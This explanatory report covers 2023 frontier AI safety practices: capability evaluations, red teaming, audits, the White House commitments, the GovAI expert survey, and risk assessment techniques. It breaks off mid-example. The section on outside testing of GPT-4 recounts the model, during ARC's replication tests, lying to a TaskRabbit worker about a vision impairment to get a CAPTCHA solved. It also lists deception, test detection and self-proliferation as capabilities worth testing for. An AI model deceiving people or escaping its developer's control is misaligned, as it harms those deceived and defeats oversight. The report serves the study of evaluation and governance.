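# The 2023 lists of AI safety best practices and how much agreement lay behind them

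## How testing AI models came to be called best practice in 2023

A best practice is a way of working that a field accepts as standard, even when no law requires it. In early 2023 AI developers had few such standards for safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had each said they aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each company checked its models in its own way before release, and no AI law in force specified what those checks should contain.

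Over the rest of the year, researchers and two governments wrote down what the checks should be. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published a survey of 51 experts in May and a review of risk assessment techniques in July. The White House also obtained promises from leading companies that month, and the UK government published a catalogue of safety processes in October. These documents concern frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their day, and the few companies that build them.

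### Four practices that recur on the lists

Risk assessment is the broadest of the practices. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) took their definition from ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management. A company identifies its risks and their sources, analyses their causes, consequences and likelihood, and then evaluates whether each risk is acceptable or needs treatment. For example, a company about to release a model that writes code might identify the risk that it will help with cyberattacks, estimate how much it adds to what attackers can already do, and decide whether that increase is acceptable.

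A dangerous capability evaluation supplies evidence for that process. It is a test of whether a model can do things that could cause serious harm. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, listed nine capabilities worth testing for:

- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- acquiring weapons
- long-horizon planning
- building new AI systems
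- situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell whether it is in a test
- self-proliferation, which includes a model's ability to copy itself out of its developer's control

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" distinguished a model's capabilities from its propensities, since a model may have a skill without tending to use it harmfully, and proposed separate "alignment evaluations" for the tendency. Its cautious rule of thumb was that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues the wrong goals. Test results then feed into a risk assessment, which informs decisions about whether to train the model, whether to deploy it and how tightly to secure it.

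Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary who tries to misuse or break it. *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (UK government, 2023) contrasted it with evaluations such as benchmarks, which produce numbers that other testers can easily reproduce. A red team looks for problems that the benchmarks missed. Companies have used the term loosely. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied OpenAI's GPT-4 model, also applied it to stress testing and boundary testing. OpenAI added in a footnote that it was working on clearer terminology, partly "to avoid false assurances".

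A third-party model audit is an examination of a model by people outside the company that built it. Shevlane and colleagues' definition requires the auditor to be independent and to work toward a judgement about whether the model is safe to deploy or to train. The second requirement distinguishes an audit from ordinary research access, where a company lets outsiders study a model but nothing has to follow from their work. They described the supply of such auditors in 2023 as "under-developed". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give a more demanding definition in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to verify a company's safety and security claims using deep access to non-public information, and to examine the company's practices as a whole as well as its models. They say AI systems still receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food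 supply chains.

### The outside testing of GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It had begun recruiting outside experts to probe the model the previous August, and eventually engaged more than 50. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, took part and tested whether the model could replicate and gather resources without human help.

ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it execute code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The testers then investigated whether this program, starting on a rented cloud server with a little money and paid access to a language model, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself more robust. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding traces on the current server, and hiring people for small jobs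 through the website TaskRabbit. In one trial the model messaged a TaskRabbit worker to get help with a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at autonomous replication, but OpenAI published two large qualifications to this result. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks in question), which might have changed its performance. ARC also lacked access to the version OpenAI released, which had a longer context length and, in some cases, better problem-solving. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to run experiments with the released version and with fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the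 released model.

The exercise was the best-known outside test of a frontier model in early 2023, a dangerous capability evaluation run as part of a red-teaming programme. METR, the organisation that ARC's evaluation team later became, described it as an informal pilot of what an audit might involve and rejected the label "audit", which some people used. The testers had signed a non-disclosure agreement and had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the company what they found. There was also no formal expectation that their findings would inform the decision to release the model, and an examination needs that link to a decision to count as an audit.

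### From company experiment to law

Two months after GPT-4's release, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, published the GovAI survey. They explained its purpose with what they called a simple model of how governance mechanisms become law:

1. Different companies experiment with different mechanisms.
2. Best practices emerge.
3. The best practices inform the work of standard-setting bodies.
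4. Legislators turn the standards into law.

For outside testing, the sequence would begin with OpenAI letting ARC examine a model. Other companies would do the same until the field came to expect it. A body such as the International Organization for Standardization would then write a standard for doing it properly, and a legislature would make that standard compulsory. Schuett and colleagues added that in practice the steps often happen in parallel. They meant the survey mainly to help best practices emerge and hoped companies would follow them voluntarily, though they thought the findings could also inform standards and legislation.

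Some of the survey's 50 statements came from what individual companies already did, such as dangerous capability evaluations, for which the survey cited OpenAI's work on GPT-4. Others, including third-party model audits, came from what companies had said they would do. The rest came from the research literature and from discussions with experts and colleagues.

The model is rather vague about how an experiment becomes a best practice. A practice might be called "best" because most companies have adopted it, because evidence shows that it reduces harm, or because experts endorse it. It can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others, and a survey of opinion measures only endorsement.

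### What companies promised in July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises.

1. The companies will red-team their models, internally and with independent experts, before major public releases. They will give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the use of tools and physical systems, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias.
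2. They will work toward sharing information with one another and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. For this they will set up or join a forum that develops shared standards.
3. They will invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and insiders. Only staff whose jobs require it will have access.
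4. They will offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who find weaknesses and disclose them responsibly.
5. They will develop watermarks or other markers of origin for AI-generated audio and images, along with tools for checking whether a piece of content came from their systems. Written text is not included.
6. They will publish a report on each significant new model, covering its safety evaluations, its limitations, its effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. They may hold back findings on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose.
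7. They will prioritise research on societal risks, including discrimination and threats to privacy.
8. They will develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats, and will support education and training.

Promises that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and anything else then on the market, so models already on sale did not have to go through the new tests. The promises would last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

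Of the four practices defined above, the text covers red teaming most clearly, and it lists dangerous capability evaluations among the things to report. It does not use the word "audit", and no company committed to holding a model back at any given level of risk. On the day of the announcement, the Associated Press (2023) reported in *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow...* that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. It also quoted James Steyer, head of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, who doubted that technology companies would keep a voluntary pledge, given their record.

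Eight more companies signed up on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. In its announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action".

### Who issued the lists, and with what authority

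None of the year's lists bound anyone in law.

| Date in 2023 | List | Issuer | Authority | Step it served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Survey on 50 practices | Schuett and colleagues at GovAI | Research finding | Emergence of best practices |
| 21 July | Eight commitments | White House and seven companies | Voluntary public promise | Company practice, in preparation for law |
| July | Review of ten risk assessment techniques | Koessler and Schuett at GovAI | Research advice | Company experiment, with methods from other industries |
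| 27 October | Catalogue of nine safety processes | UK government | Point of reference for companies | Emergence of best practices |

Only the survey described its aim in terms of the four steps, and the other lists fit them less neatly. The White House called its commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", so it had law in mind from the start, but the commitments themselves were promises about company practice. Koessler and Schuett looked to finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories for methods that AGI companies could try.

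The UK government produced its catalogue as part of its preparations for the AI Safety Summit, which it hosted on 1 and 2 November. The Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit, and six did so on 27 October: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The government released the catalogue the same day to help readers judge those policies. It called the document "a potential menu" and said that readers should not take it as policy that companies had to enact.

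The lists also drew on one another. Six of the nine processes in the UK catalogue came from the July commitments, and Koessler and Schuett cited the May survey to explain why guidance on risk assessment was worth having. The same item appearing on several lists is therefore weaker evidence of independent agreement than it seems.

Two of the issuers were careful about the term "best practice". Schuett and colleagues wrote in May that best practices "have not yet emerged", and the UK government wrote much the same in October, in the press release for its catalogue, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Yet the survey had found that 98% of respondents agreed that AGI companies should carry out risk assessments before deployment, run dangerous capability evaluations, and commission third-party model audits and external red teams. Hardly anyone had yet done such audits. The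 experts may have settled on a standard and been waiting for companies to meet it, or they may have shared a wish for somebody to check these models without having begun to argue about how. The percentage alone doesn't show which.

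## The GovAI survey of 51 experts

The 98% figure comes from a short online questionnaire. Schuett and colleagues emailed it to 92 people they considered leading experts, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023, a response rate of 55.4%. The median respondent took 11 minutes, which is about 13 seconds per statement for anyone who rated all 50.

### How the survey worked

The researchers chose whom to invite in four steps. They picked sectors (AGI companies, universities, civil society, and a mixed group that included government and consulting firms), then organisations within each sector, then experts within each organisation, and finally some individuals who worked at none of those organisations. This is a purposive sample, meaning that researchers select people for their expertise rather than at random. About half of the 51 respondents worked at AGI companies.

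The questionnaire began by defining "AGI labs" as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The researchers also included Microsoft and Meta because those companies do similar research, such as training very large models. They defined "practices" as internal policies, processes and organisational structures intended to reduce risk.

Respondents then rated statements about what these companies should do. The scale had five points, from "strongly disagree" (-2) through "neither agree nor disagree" (0) to "strongly agree" (2). Respondents could also answer "I don't know". The researchers excluded those answers from a statement's mean score but counted them when calculating the percentage of people who agreed. A statement that drew many "I don't know" answers can therefore have a fairly high mean despite a low percentage of agreement.

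All 51 experts rated each of the 30 compulsory statements, and between 36 and 39 rated each of the 20 optional ones. Respondents did not have to give reasons. At the end, they could name practices they thought the list had missed.

The answers were anonymous, and the researchers collected names and affiliations in a separate form. They had registered their analysis plan in advance and mostly kept to it. One departure was dropping the regressions meant to test whether sector or gender affected the answers, because the sample was too small.

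### Where the statements came from

The researchers drew on company practice, company plans, research papers and conversations with experts. Some companies already assessed risks before deployment. For this practice, the researchers cited OpenAI's published lessons from releasing language models and DeepMind's account of how it decided to release AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures.

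The statement on third-party audits has a precedent in OpenAI's February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in which chief executive Sam Altman wrote that efforts like OpenAI's should "submit to independent audits before releasing new systems". Schuett and colleagues found no similar announcement from Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

One of the research papers was *Auditing large language models* (2023), which Schuett wrote with Mökander, Kirk and Floridi. It distinguishes three kinds of audit. A governance audit examines a company's processes, a model audit examines the model itself, and an application audit examines a product built on the model. The paper argues that these audits give effective assurance only when someone coordinates them. The survey had separate statements on model audits and governance audits, but none on application audits.

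Schuett and colleagues gave no rule for deciding which candidates made the final 50. An evaluator quoted in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (Reinstein and Pacchiardi, 2025) suggested adding one, partly because companies might be expected to agree with statements taken from their own practice.

### The overall result

The mean score across all 50 statements was 1.39, a little under halfway between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. A majority agreed with 49 of the 50 statements and *strongly* agreed with 28.

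Respondents gave 2,285 ratings in total. Adding up the published counts gives:

| Answer | Ratings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly or somewhat agree | 1,961 | 85.8% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 123 | 5.4% |
| Strongly or somewhat disagree | 103 | 4.5% |
| I don't know | 98 | 4.3% |

(The share of agreement is slightly higher here than in the average for statements, because the compulsory statements attracted more answers and also tended to be more popular.)

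Seven statements met no disagreement. They concerned risk assessment before deployment, dangerous capability evaluations, safety restrictions, publishing a strategy for keeping AI systems safe and aligned, sharing security information within the industry, checking customers' identities, and having a significant fraction of staff work on safety instead of capabilities.

Schuett and colleagues checked whether the averages hid groups of experts with opposing views. They used k-means clustering, a method that sorts people into groups with similar answers, and included each person's gender and sector in the data. Four groups fitted best, but they overlapped too much to be useful. This is weak evidence against a hidden split, and the researchers warned that the small sample might explain why no clear groups appeared.

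### What 98% means

With 51 respondents, 98% is 50 people. The tables GovAI published with the survey show how many of those 50 agreed strongly, how many agreed moderately, and how the remaining person answered. Each statement in the table below began with "AGI labs should".

| Practice | Wording | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Remaining answer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | "take extensive measures to identify, analyze, and evaluate risks from powerful models" before deployment | 47 | 3 | Neither | 1.90 |
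| Dangerous capability evaluations | "run evaluations to assess their models' dangerous capabilities" | 44 | 6 | I don't know | 1.88 |
| Third-party model audits | "commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models" | 43 | 7 | Somewhat disagree | 1.80 |
| Safety restrictions | "establish appropriate safety restrictions for powerful models after deployment" | 42 | 8 | Neither | 1.80 |
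| Red teaming | "commission external red teams before deploying powerful models" | 42 | 8 | Strongly disagree | 1.76 |

Two of these statements came with examples. The examples of dangerous capabilities were misuse potential, the ability to manipulate people, and power-seeking behaviour. The examples of safety restrictions were limits on who can use a model, how they can use it, and whether it can reach the internet.

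The order within this group means very little. If the one person who strongly disagreed with red teaming had stayed neutral, red teaming would have tied with third-party audits. Monitoring how people use a deployed system and reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it also had 50 supporters out of 51, but slightly fewer strong supporters. The researchers' list of five therefore depends on the mean scores rather than the 98% agreement.

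These five practices had stronger support than much of the list, with more than four in five respondents choosing the highest level of agreement for each. It was less clear exactly what they were supporting. The statement on audits, for example, did not specify who would count as a third party, how much access the auditor would have, or whether a bad result would stop the release.

### Support for the rest of the list

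Pausing had nearly as much support as the top group. Of the 51 respondents, 47 agreed that a company should pause development if it detects "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", including 38 who agreed strongly. Schuett and colleagues thought it was still unclear exactly what a company should do if it found such capabilities, and whether several companies could feasibly pause together. Forty-eight respondents also wanted a risk assessment before training begins, which would catch some problems earlier than a check before release. The researchers found no public evidence that any AGI company did this.

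Information security was popular too. Of the 38 people who rated protection against espionage, 37 supported it. Forty-five of 51 supported a more demanding statement, that companies should scale up their security with the capabilities of their models until it matches or exceeds that of intelligence agencies.

Respondents were cooler about particular ways of releasing a model. Safety restrictions in general scored 1.80, but three specific release strategies scored much lower:

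- Staged deployment, which starts with few users and applications and expands as confidence grows, scored 1.33.
- Refusing to open-source a powerful model without showing that it is safe enough scored 1.25.
- Offering powerful models only through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers use a model without obtaining a copy of it, scored 1.19.

The researchers suspected that the right strategy depends on circumstances that such short statements could not include.

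Another group of statements covered practices from ordinary corporate governance: a board risk committee (30 of 37 agreed), a chief risk officer (30 of 38), and an internal audit team that reports to the board and is independent of senior management (44 of 51). As far as Schuett and colleagues could tell from public information, no AGI company had any of these, which they called "a noticeable gap". The lower scores are more likely due to respondents' unfamiliarity with these structures than to a lack of precedent. Banks routinely have them, and about one respondent in ten answered "I don't know" for the committee and for the officer.

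Only a few statements mentioned governments. Forty of the 51 respondents thought companies should register large training runs with "an appropriate state actor", a phrase the researchers left vague on purpose. They guessed that the score was only 1.06 because respondents were unsure which state actor would be appropriate.

### The least popular practices

Five statements had mean scores below 0.95:

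| Practice | People who rated it | Agree | Neither | Disagree | I don't know | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify other labs before deploying a powerful model | 38 | 16 (42.1%) | 11 | 5 | 6 | 0.44 |
| Avoid capability jumps | 37 | 21 (56.8%) | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.64 |
| Let researchers from other labs scrutinise a model before deployment | 39 | 23 (59.0%) | 3 | 6 | 7 | 0.72 |
| Notify people whom a model will harm before deploying it | 36 | 20 (55.6%) | 6 | 2 | 8 | 0.89 |
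| Notify a state actor before deployment | 51 | 37 (72.5%) | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0.90 |

Notifying other labs was the one practice without majority support. Of the 32 people who gave an opinion, half agreed with it, few opposed it, and more were neutral about it than about any other practice. Schuett and colleagues wondered whether some respondents thought the idea was unrealistic, and suggested that it might be more feasible than it looked. They pointed out that OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day that Anthropic released Claude, which they thought was probably not a coincidence.

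Avoiding capability jumps means not deploying a model "much more capable than any existing models". This practice drew the highest rate of disagreement in the survey, 16.2%, or six people. It is also perhaps the hardest practice on the list to reconcile with an AGI company's business, since these companies compete to release better models than their rivals.

Four of the five would have a company tell or show outsiders something before a release. The reluctance seems to have been about advance notice, because respondents supported other kinds of openness toward competitors and governments. Forty-nine of 51 agreed that companies should report accidents and near misses to state actors and other AGI companies, and 35 of 38 agreed that companies should share information about security threats with one another. Third-party audits and external red teams also involve outsiders before a release, but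 the company commissions them itself.

A low mean can also come from divided opinion. Seven of the 51 respondents disagreed that companies should open-source powerful models only if they can show that doing so is safe enough, while 29 strongly agreed. Seven respondents also disagreed that a significant update to a model should go through the same process as a new model, including another risk assessment. Most respondents had a view on these two questions and a minority rejected the practice, whereas many had no firm view on notifying other labs.

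### Statements that respondents did not understand

Enterprise risk management had the highest rate of "I don't know" answers, at 25.5% (13 of 51 people). This means managing all of an organisation's risks within a single framework. The survey statement gave two examples, ISO 31000 and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. Schuett and colleagues concluded that many respondents knew neither the concept nor the examples, and wrote that they should have explained the concept more accessibly.

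Its result depends a good deal on whether those 13 people are counted. Twenty-nine respondents agreed with the practice, which is 56.9% of all 51 but 76.3% of the 38 who gave an opinion. Only three disagreed, so the 56.9% figure is low more because of unfamiliarity than opposition.

A noticeable share of respondents had no answer for four more statements. The rates were 22.2% for notifying affected parties, 17.9% for scrutiny by other labs, 15.8% for notifying other labs, and 13.7% for complying with information security standards. The last statement named ISO/IEC 27001 and the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, which the researchers thought may have been too specific for some respondents. For the other three, they could not tell whether the wording or the practice itself had made people unsure.

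### What the respondents would have added

When the researchers asked what was missing, respondents proposed another 50 practices. Many concerned matters that the original list had barely touched:

- **Public involvement.** Companies should take part in citizens' assemblies, or consult the public and civil society on how much risk is acceptable.
- **Profit and public benefit.** A company's structure should allow it to give up profit for the good of society. Several people raised this theme, and one suggested protection against lawsuits over such decisions.
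- **Limits set in advance.** Companies should draw "red lines" for their work, consider caps on the size of models, and keep open a way to stop pursuing AGI if they cannot build it safely.
- **Disclosure.** Companies should reveal where training data comes from, what labour went into a model, and what its environmental costs are.
- **People inside the company.** Companies should protect whistleblowers and encourage employees to criticise decisions.
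- **Automated research.** Companies should track how far their models can automate AI research and development, and report the results.
- **The AI systems themselves.** Companies should limit harms that could arise if AI systems turn out to be sentient or to deserve moral consideration.

Only two of the 50 came from more than one person, and two people suggested each. One was some form of internal review board. The other was a "merge-and-assist" clause, a promise to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project is safety-conscious and close to building AGI. OpenAI put such a promise in its charter in 2018.

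Respondents rarely named the same practices in answer to the open question, so it showed much less agreement than the rating scale. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the list already included the most obvious practices and the researchers had asked only for omissions. Still, the rating scale didn't require respondents to choose between practices, so they could rate all of them highly.

The new list also partly overlaps with the old one. Both include registering large training runs, although the new version specifies that companies should disclose the computing power, the data and the number of parameters. Two of the 50 new practices are nearly identical to each other, since both would have companies develop realistic models of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Schuett and colleagues took the additions as a sign that the 50 practices in their survey would not be enough for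 good governance.

### The workshop of 5 May

Three days before the survey closed, the researchers held a one-hour online workshop, to which they invited the same 92 people; 21 came. The discussion followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The researchers also reminded people at the workshop to fill in the survey, so some respondents may have discussed the subject with one another before answering.

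The first topic was obstacles to best practices. One participant suggested separating the obstacles to identifying the best practices from the obstacles to getting companies to adopt them.

| Obstacles to working out best practices | Obstacles to adoption |
|---|---|
| No suitable criteria for evaluation, for example in model audits or dangerous capability evaluations | Collective action: a company might give up profit for safety only if its rivals do the same |
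| No agreed definitions of terms such as AGI | Racing: a company may fear that a less responsible rival will get there first |
| A field that changes quickly, while practices take time to refine | Antitrust law, which may restrict cooperation between competitors |
| Different views on how soon AGI will arrive | Liability: lawyers could use a company's disclosures about risk against it in court |
| Existing initiatives that do not address the specific problems of AGI companies | |
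| Uncertainty about matters such as AI's effects on the economy and national security | |

Several of these obstacles apply to practices that had strong support in the survey. Of the 37 people who rated the idea, 32 wanted companies to publish the results of their internal risk assessments, with exceptions for sensitive information, and to justify the risks they were still willing to take. After an accident, a claimant's lawyer could use such a document against the company. Nobody opposed sharing security information among competitors, but that kind of cooperation raises antitrust questions.

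The lack of criteria matters most for audits. In the survey, 50 of 51 people wanted a third-party audit before a company deploys a powerful model. At the workshop, participants named missing evaluation criteria as an obstacle and asked what a robust system of auditing would consist of. People can want audits before the criteria are settled, so the survey showed support for auditing even though what an audit should involve had not been settled.

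Participants listed other questions for research, including how to design tests that could disprove a claim that a system is aligned, how to set and update thresholds (for instance, for the computing power used in training), and how to let outsiders examine a model without exposing sensitive information. They also asked how a company could monitor the use of its systems while respecting users' privacy.

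Enforcement was a central theme in the discussion of how to make progress. Some participants wanted a third party to check whether companies followed the practices, partly because it could voice concerns more freely. Others wanted outside pressure through binding regulation or greater public awareness. Another suggestion was to compare in detail what each company already did. Schuett and colleagues recorded these as suggestions and took no vote, so the workshop shows which problems experts had in mind but not how many shared each concern.

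### Limitations that the researchers acknowledged

Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was small, that they had probably missed some leading experts, and that their selection was likely biased towards people they knew. Those who replied may also have differed from those who did not. They had focused almost entirely on finding people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and they recommended that future surveys include specialists in safety engineering and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, as well as people earlier in their careers.

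The researchers defended the sample's size by arguing that the field was small and that the 92 people they had invited included a large share of its leading experts. This is a reasonable defense of the overall sample, but it does not help with comparisons between subgroups. Employees of AGI companies, for instance, agreed more on average than people in academia or civil society, but the researchers cautioned that tests on such small groups can be unreliable.

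Another problem is that the rating scale recorded how strongly people agreed but not why. A respondent might support external red teams because they find dangerous flaws, because they reassure the public, or because they seem harmless, and each reason would lead to a different kind of red team.

The statements were also deliberately abstract, to convey the general idea of each practice in a few words. The researchers suspected that this had raised the level of agreement. They also had not specified when a company should adopt a practice, so some respondents may have had the present in mind and others a time three to five years away, or whenever AGI seemed close. Two people could strongly agree that companies should commission audits and still disagree about whether any company needed one in 2023.

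Most of the survey's statements said that companies should do something, but the one on APIs said that they should "strongly consider" it. Schuett and colleagues thought that a firmer version might have scored even lower.

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues nevertheless regarded the broad agreement as "a feature, not a bug". They thought a survey like this could identify the practices that people support in principle, and others could then work out how to carry them out. *New Survey*, the summary they published on 5 June, repeats the point. Its title announces a "broad expert consensus", and the text says that future work "needs to figure out the details of these practices".

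## Risk assessment techniques proposed for AGI companies

In the GovAI survey, 98% of respondents supported risk assessment before deployment, but the statement they rated did not specify any methods. Two months later, in July 2023, Koessler and Schuett proposed ten. They reviewed how other industries assess risk, chose techniques that seemed to suit catastrophic risks from AI, and explained how an AGI company could use each one. They loosely defined "catastrophic" as widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths.

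They did not claim that the techniques were original. They wrote that many would be obvious to a risk manager in another industry, and that they wanted to make sure AGI companies knew about these techniques too.

### How Koessler and Schuett chose the techniques

They started from IEC 31010, an international standard that catalogues risk assessment techniques. To this they added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, which they found in guidelines and textbooks and by consulting risk management experts. That gave them more than 100 candidates, from which they dropped four kinds:

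- **Techniques that cover only business risks.** An AI catastrophe would harm society and not just the company. Value at risk, which estimates how much money an investor could lose, therefore went out.
- **Techniques that neglect rare, extreme events.** Experts generally regard AI catastrophes as unlikely but very severe.
- **Techniques for keeping people reliable at routine tasks.** AGI companies seemed to have no routine task that could lead to catastrophe if an employee did it badly.
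- **Techniques for checking hardware.** These include fault tree analysis, which works back from a failure to the combinations of causes behind it, and event tree analysis, which works forward from a first event through a series of yes-or-no branches.

Koessler and Schuett added that companies should reconsider human reliability techniques if employees began to oversee dangerous AI systems, and hardware techniques if AI became part of critical infrastructure.

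Among the remaining candidates, they favoured techniques that can handle complex interactions, combine the views of people with different knowledge, and clarify how the future might develop. They also preferred qualitative techniques to quantitative ones, because there is no track record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a probability, but they thought companies should at least try to quantify the risks.

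| Step | Technique | Strength of recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Scenario analysis | Recommended |
| Identification | Fishbone method | Recommended |
| Identification | Risk typologies and taxonomies | Strongly recommended |
| Analysis | Causal mapping | Recommended |
| Analysis | Delphi technique | Strongly recommended |
| Analysis | Cross-impact analysis | Encouraged |
| Analysis | Bow tie analysis | Recommended |
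| Analysis | System-theoretic process analysis | Encouraged |
| Evaluation | Checklists | Encouraged |
| Evaluation | Risk matrices | Strongly recommended |

"Encouraged" is the weakest of the three grades. The effort a technique requires seems to have influenced its grade, since the two most complicated techniques on the list, cross-impact analysis and system-theoretic process analysis, were both graded "encouraged". Koessler and Schuett used their judgement to select and grade the techniques. They reviewed how the techniques had performed elsewhere but did not test them at an AI company.

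### Identifying risks

A fictional example, with invented experts and figures, shows how the techniques work. Suppose a company is about to train a new model and wants to assess the risk that someone steals the model's weights within a year. A thief with the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards.

In scenario analysis, a company works forward from the present. It picks a few driving forces, meaning events or trends that will shape its situation, combines them into possible futures, and asks what risks each would bring. For example, it might consider whether state-backed hackers begin to target AI companies, and whether it keeps the weights only in its own data centre or also stores copies with cloud providers. These two forces give four scenarios. In the worst, state-backed hackers pursue weights held in several places. There is little evidence that such scenarios come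 true, and the technique includes no method for choosing the forces. Koessler and Schuett nevertheless recommended it for periods from a few months to several years and for emergencies such as a leaked model.

The fishbone method works backward from an undesired event. Staff write the event at the head of a diagram shaped like a fish skeleton, draw broad categories of causes as the bones, and keep asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until they run out of useful answers. For stolen model weights, the categories might be people, equipment, procedures and management. Under "people", staff might write that a thief logs in with an employee's password. Asking how the thief got the password might lead them to a fake login page, and asking why the password was enough might lead them to the company's failure to require a physical security key. Koessler and Schuett recommended trying the method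 largely because it is quick and simple. But it cannot represent feedback between causes, and anyone who forgets a category will probably miss all the causes in it.

Typologies and taxonomies sort risks into categories. Strictly, a typology is based on concepts and a taxonomy on data. Koessler and Schuett therefore thought typologies better suited to AI catastrophes, which have never happened, and taxonomies to their sources, for which some data exist. The company in the example could sort thefts by who commits them (an outsider, an employee or a supplier) and by how (over the network, through physical access or through bribery), which gives nine combinations. Going through them might lead someone to notice that nobody has considered theft by a supplier with physical access, such as the maintenance crew at the data centre.

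A good taxonomy takes a lot of work (Google DeepMind's taxonomy of risks from language models had 23 authors), and even then it will probably miss some risks. Koessler and Schuett still strongly recommended the technique, partly because several other techniques need a list of categories to start from. They advised companies to keep at least two typologies of catastrophic risks and review them every three or six months.

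### Analysing causes, likelihood and controls

Causal mapping shows how risks affect one another. A group brainstorms events, clusters the related ones, draws arrows from causes to effects, and looks for loops and for events with many arrows. In the weight-theft example, a security scare leads the company to tighten access. Researchers then work more slowly, managers grant exceptions to meet a project deadline, and the exceptions make theft easier. A fishbone diagram could not show this loop. Causal mapping does not normally produce probabilities, and a group exercise can be hard to run. Koessler and Schuett recommended it, especially for competition between AI companies, where each company's decisions influence the others'.

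The Delphi technique is a way of collecting forecasts. Several experts answer the same question separately and explain their reasoning. An organiser then shares the answers and reasons without names, and the experts may revise their estimates. Two to four rounds are typical. The company might ask five experts how likely a theft of the weights is within the next year:

| Invented estimates | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D | Expert E | Median | Mean |
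|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2% | 5% | 8% | 20% | 40% | 8% | 15% |
| Round 2 | 6% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 14% | 10% | 10% |

Unlike an ordinary poll, the technique has experts exchange the reasons for their estimates. Expert E gave a high estimate in the first round because some contractors shared accounts. Expert A, who had not known this, raised their own estimate. Expert E then learned from another answer that the shared accounts could not reach the finished weights, and lowered theirs.

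For near-term forecasts and known quantities, Delphi is usually more accurate than either the average of separate guesses or an unstructured discussion. Koessler and Schuett found only one study of its long-term accuracy, a 30-year forecast about the mental health profession in the United States. Participants correctly predicted whether a scenario would occur in 14 of 18 cases. This is weak evidence for using Delphi on unprecedented AI risks, and five experts who converge on an estimate of 10% can all be wrong. Outside experts may also need confidential information that the company won't share. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommended the technique for key risks but warned against taking its results at face value.

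Cross-impact analysis adds conditional probabilities. Experts estimate how likely each event is by itself and how likely it would be if each of the other events happened. Suppose the experts see a 25% chance that a state-backed group will target the company this year. They put the chance of theft at 28% if that happens and 4% if it doesn't. The overall chance is then:

0.25 × 0.28 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.10

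This matches the 10% from the Delphi exercise. Had the experts said 50% instead of 28%, the total would have been 15.5%, and they would have had to revise one of their estimates. The company can also test a decision this way. If announcing the new model early would raise the chance of being a target from 25% to 50%, and the other estimates stayed the same, the chance of theft would rise to 16%.

Cross-impact analysis of dozens of events requires software and can take months. Koessler and Schuett found no empirical studies of its accuracy. They noted that it usually relies on Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random values to see which outcomes are common and may therefore neglect extreme ones. This is awkward, because they had rejected Monte Carlo simulation as a separate technique partly for that reason. They only encouraged companies to use cross-impact analysis, and only before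 particularly important decisions.

Bow tie analysis examines controls, the measures that are supposed to stop a risk or limit its damage. The undesired event goes in the middle of the diagram, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive controls stand between the causes and the event, and reactive controls between the event and its consequences. The technique doesn't require numbers, but they help to show what each barrier contributes. The left side of the company's bow tie might look like this:

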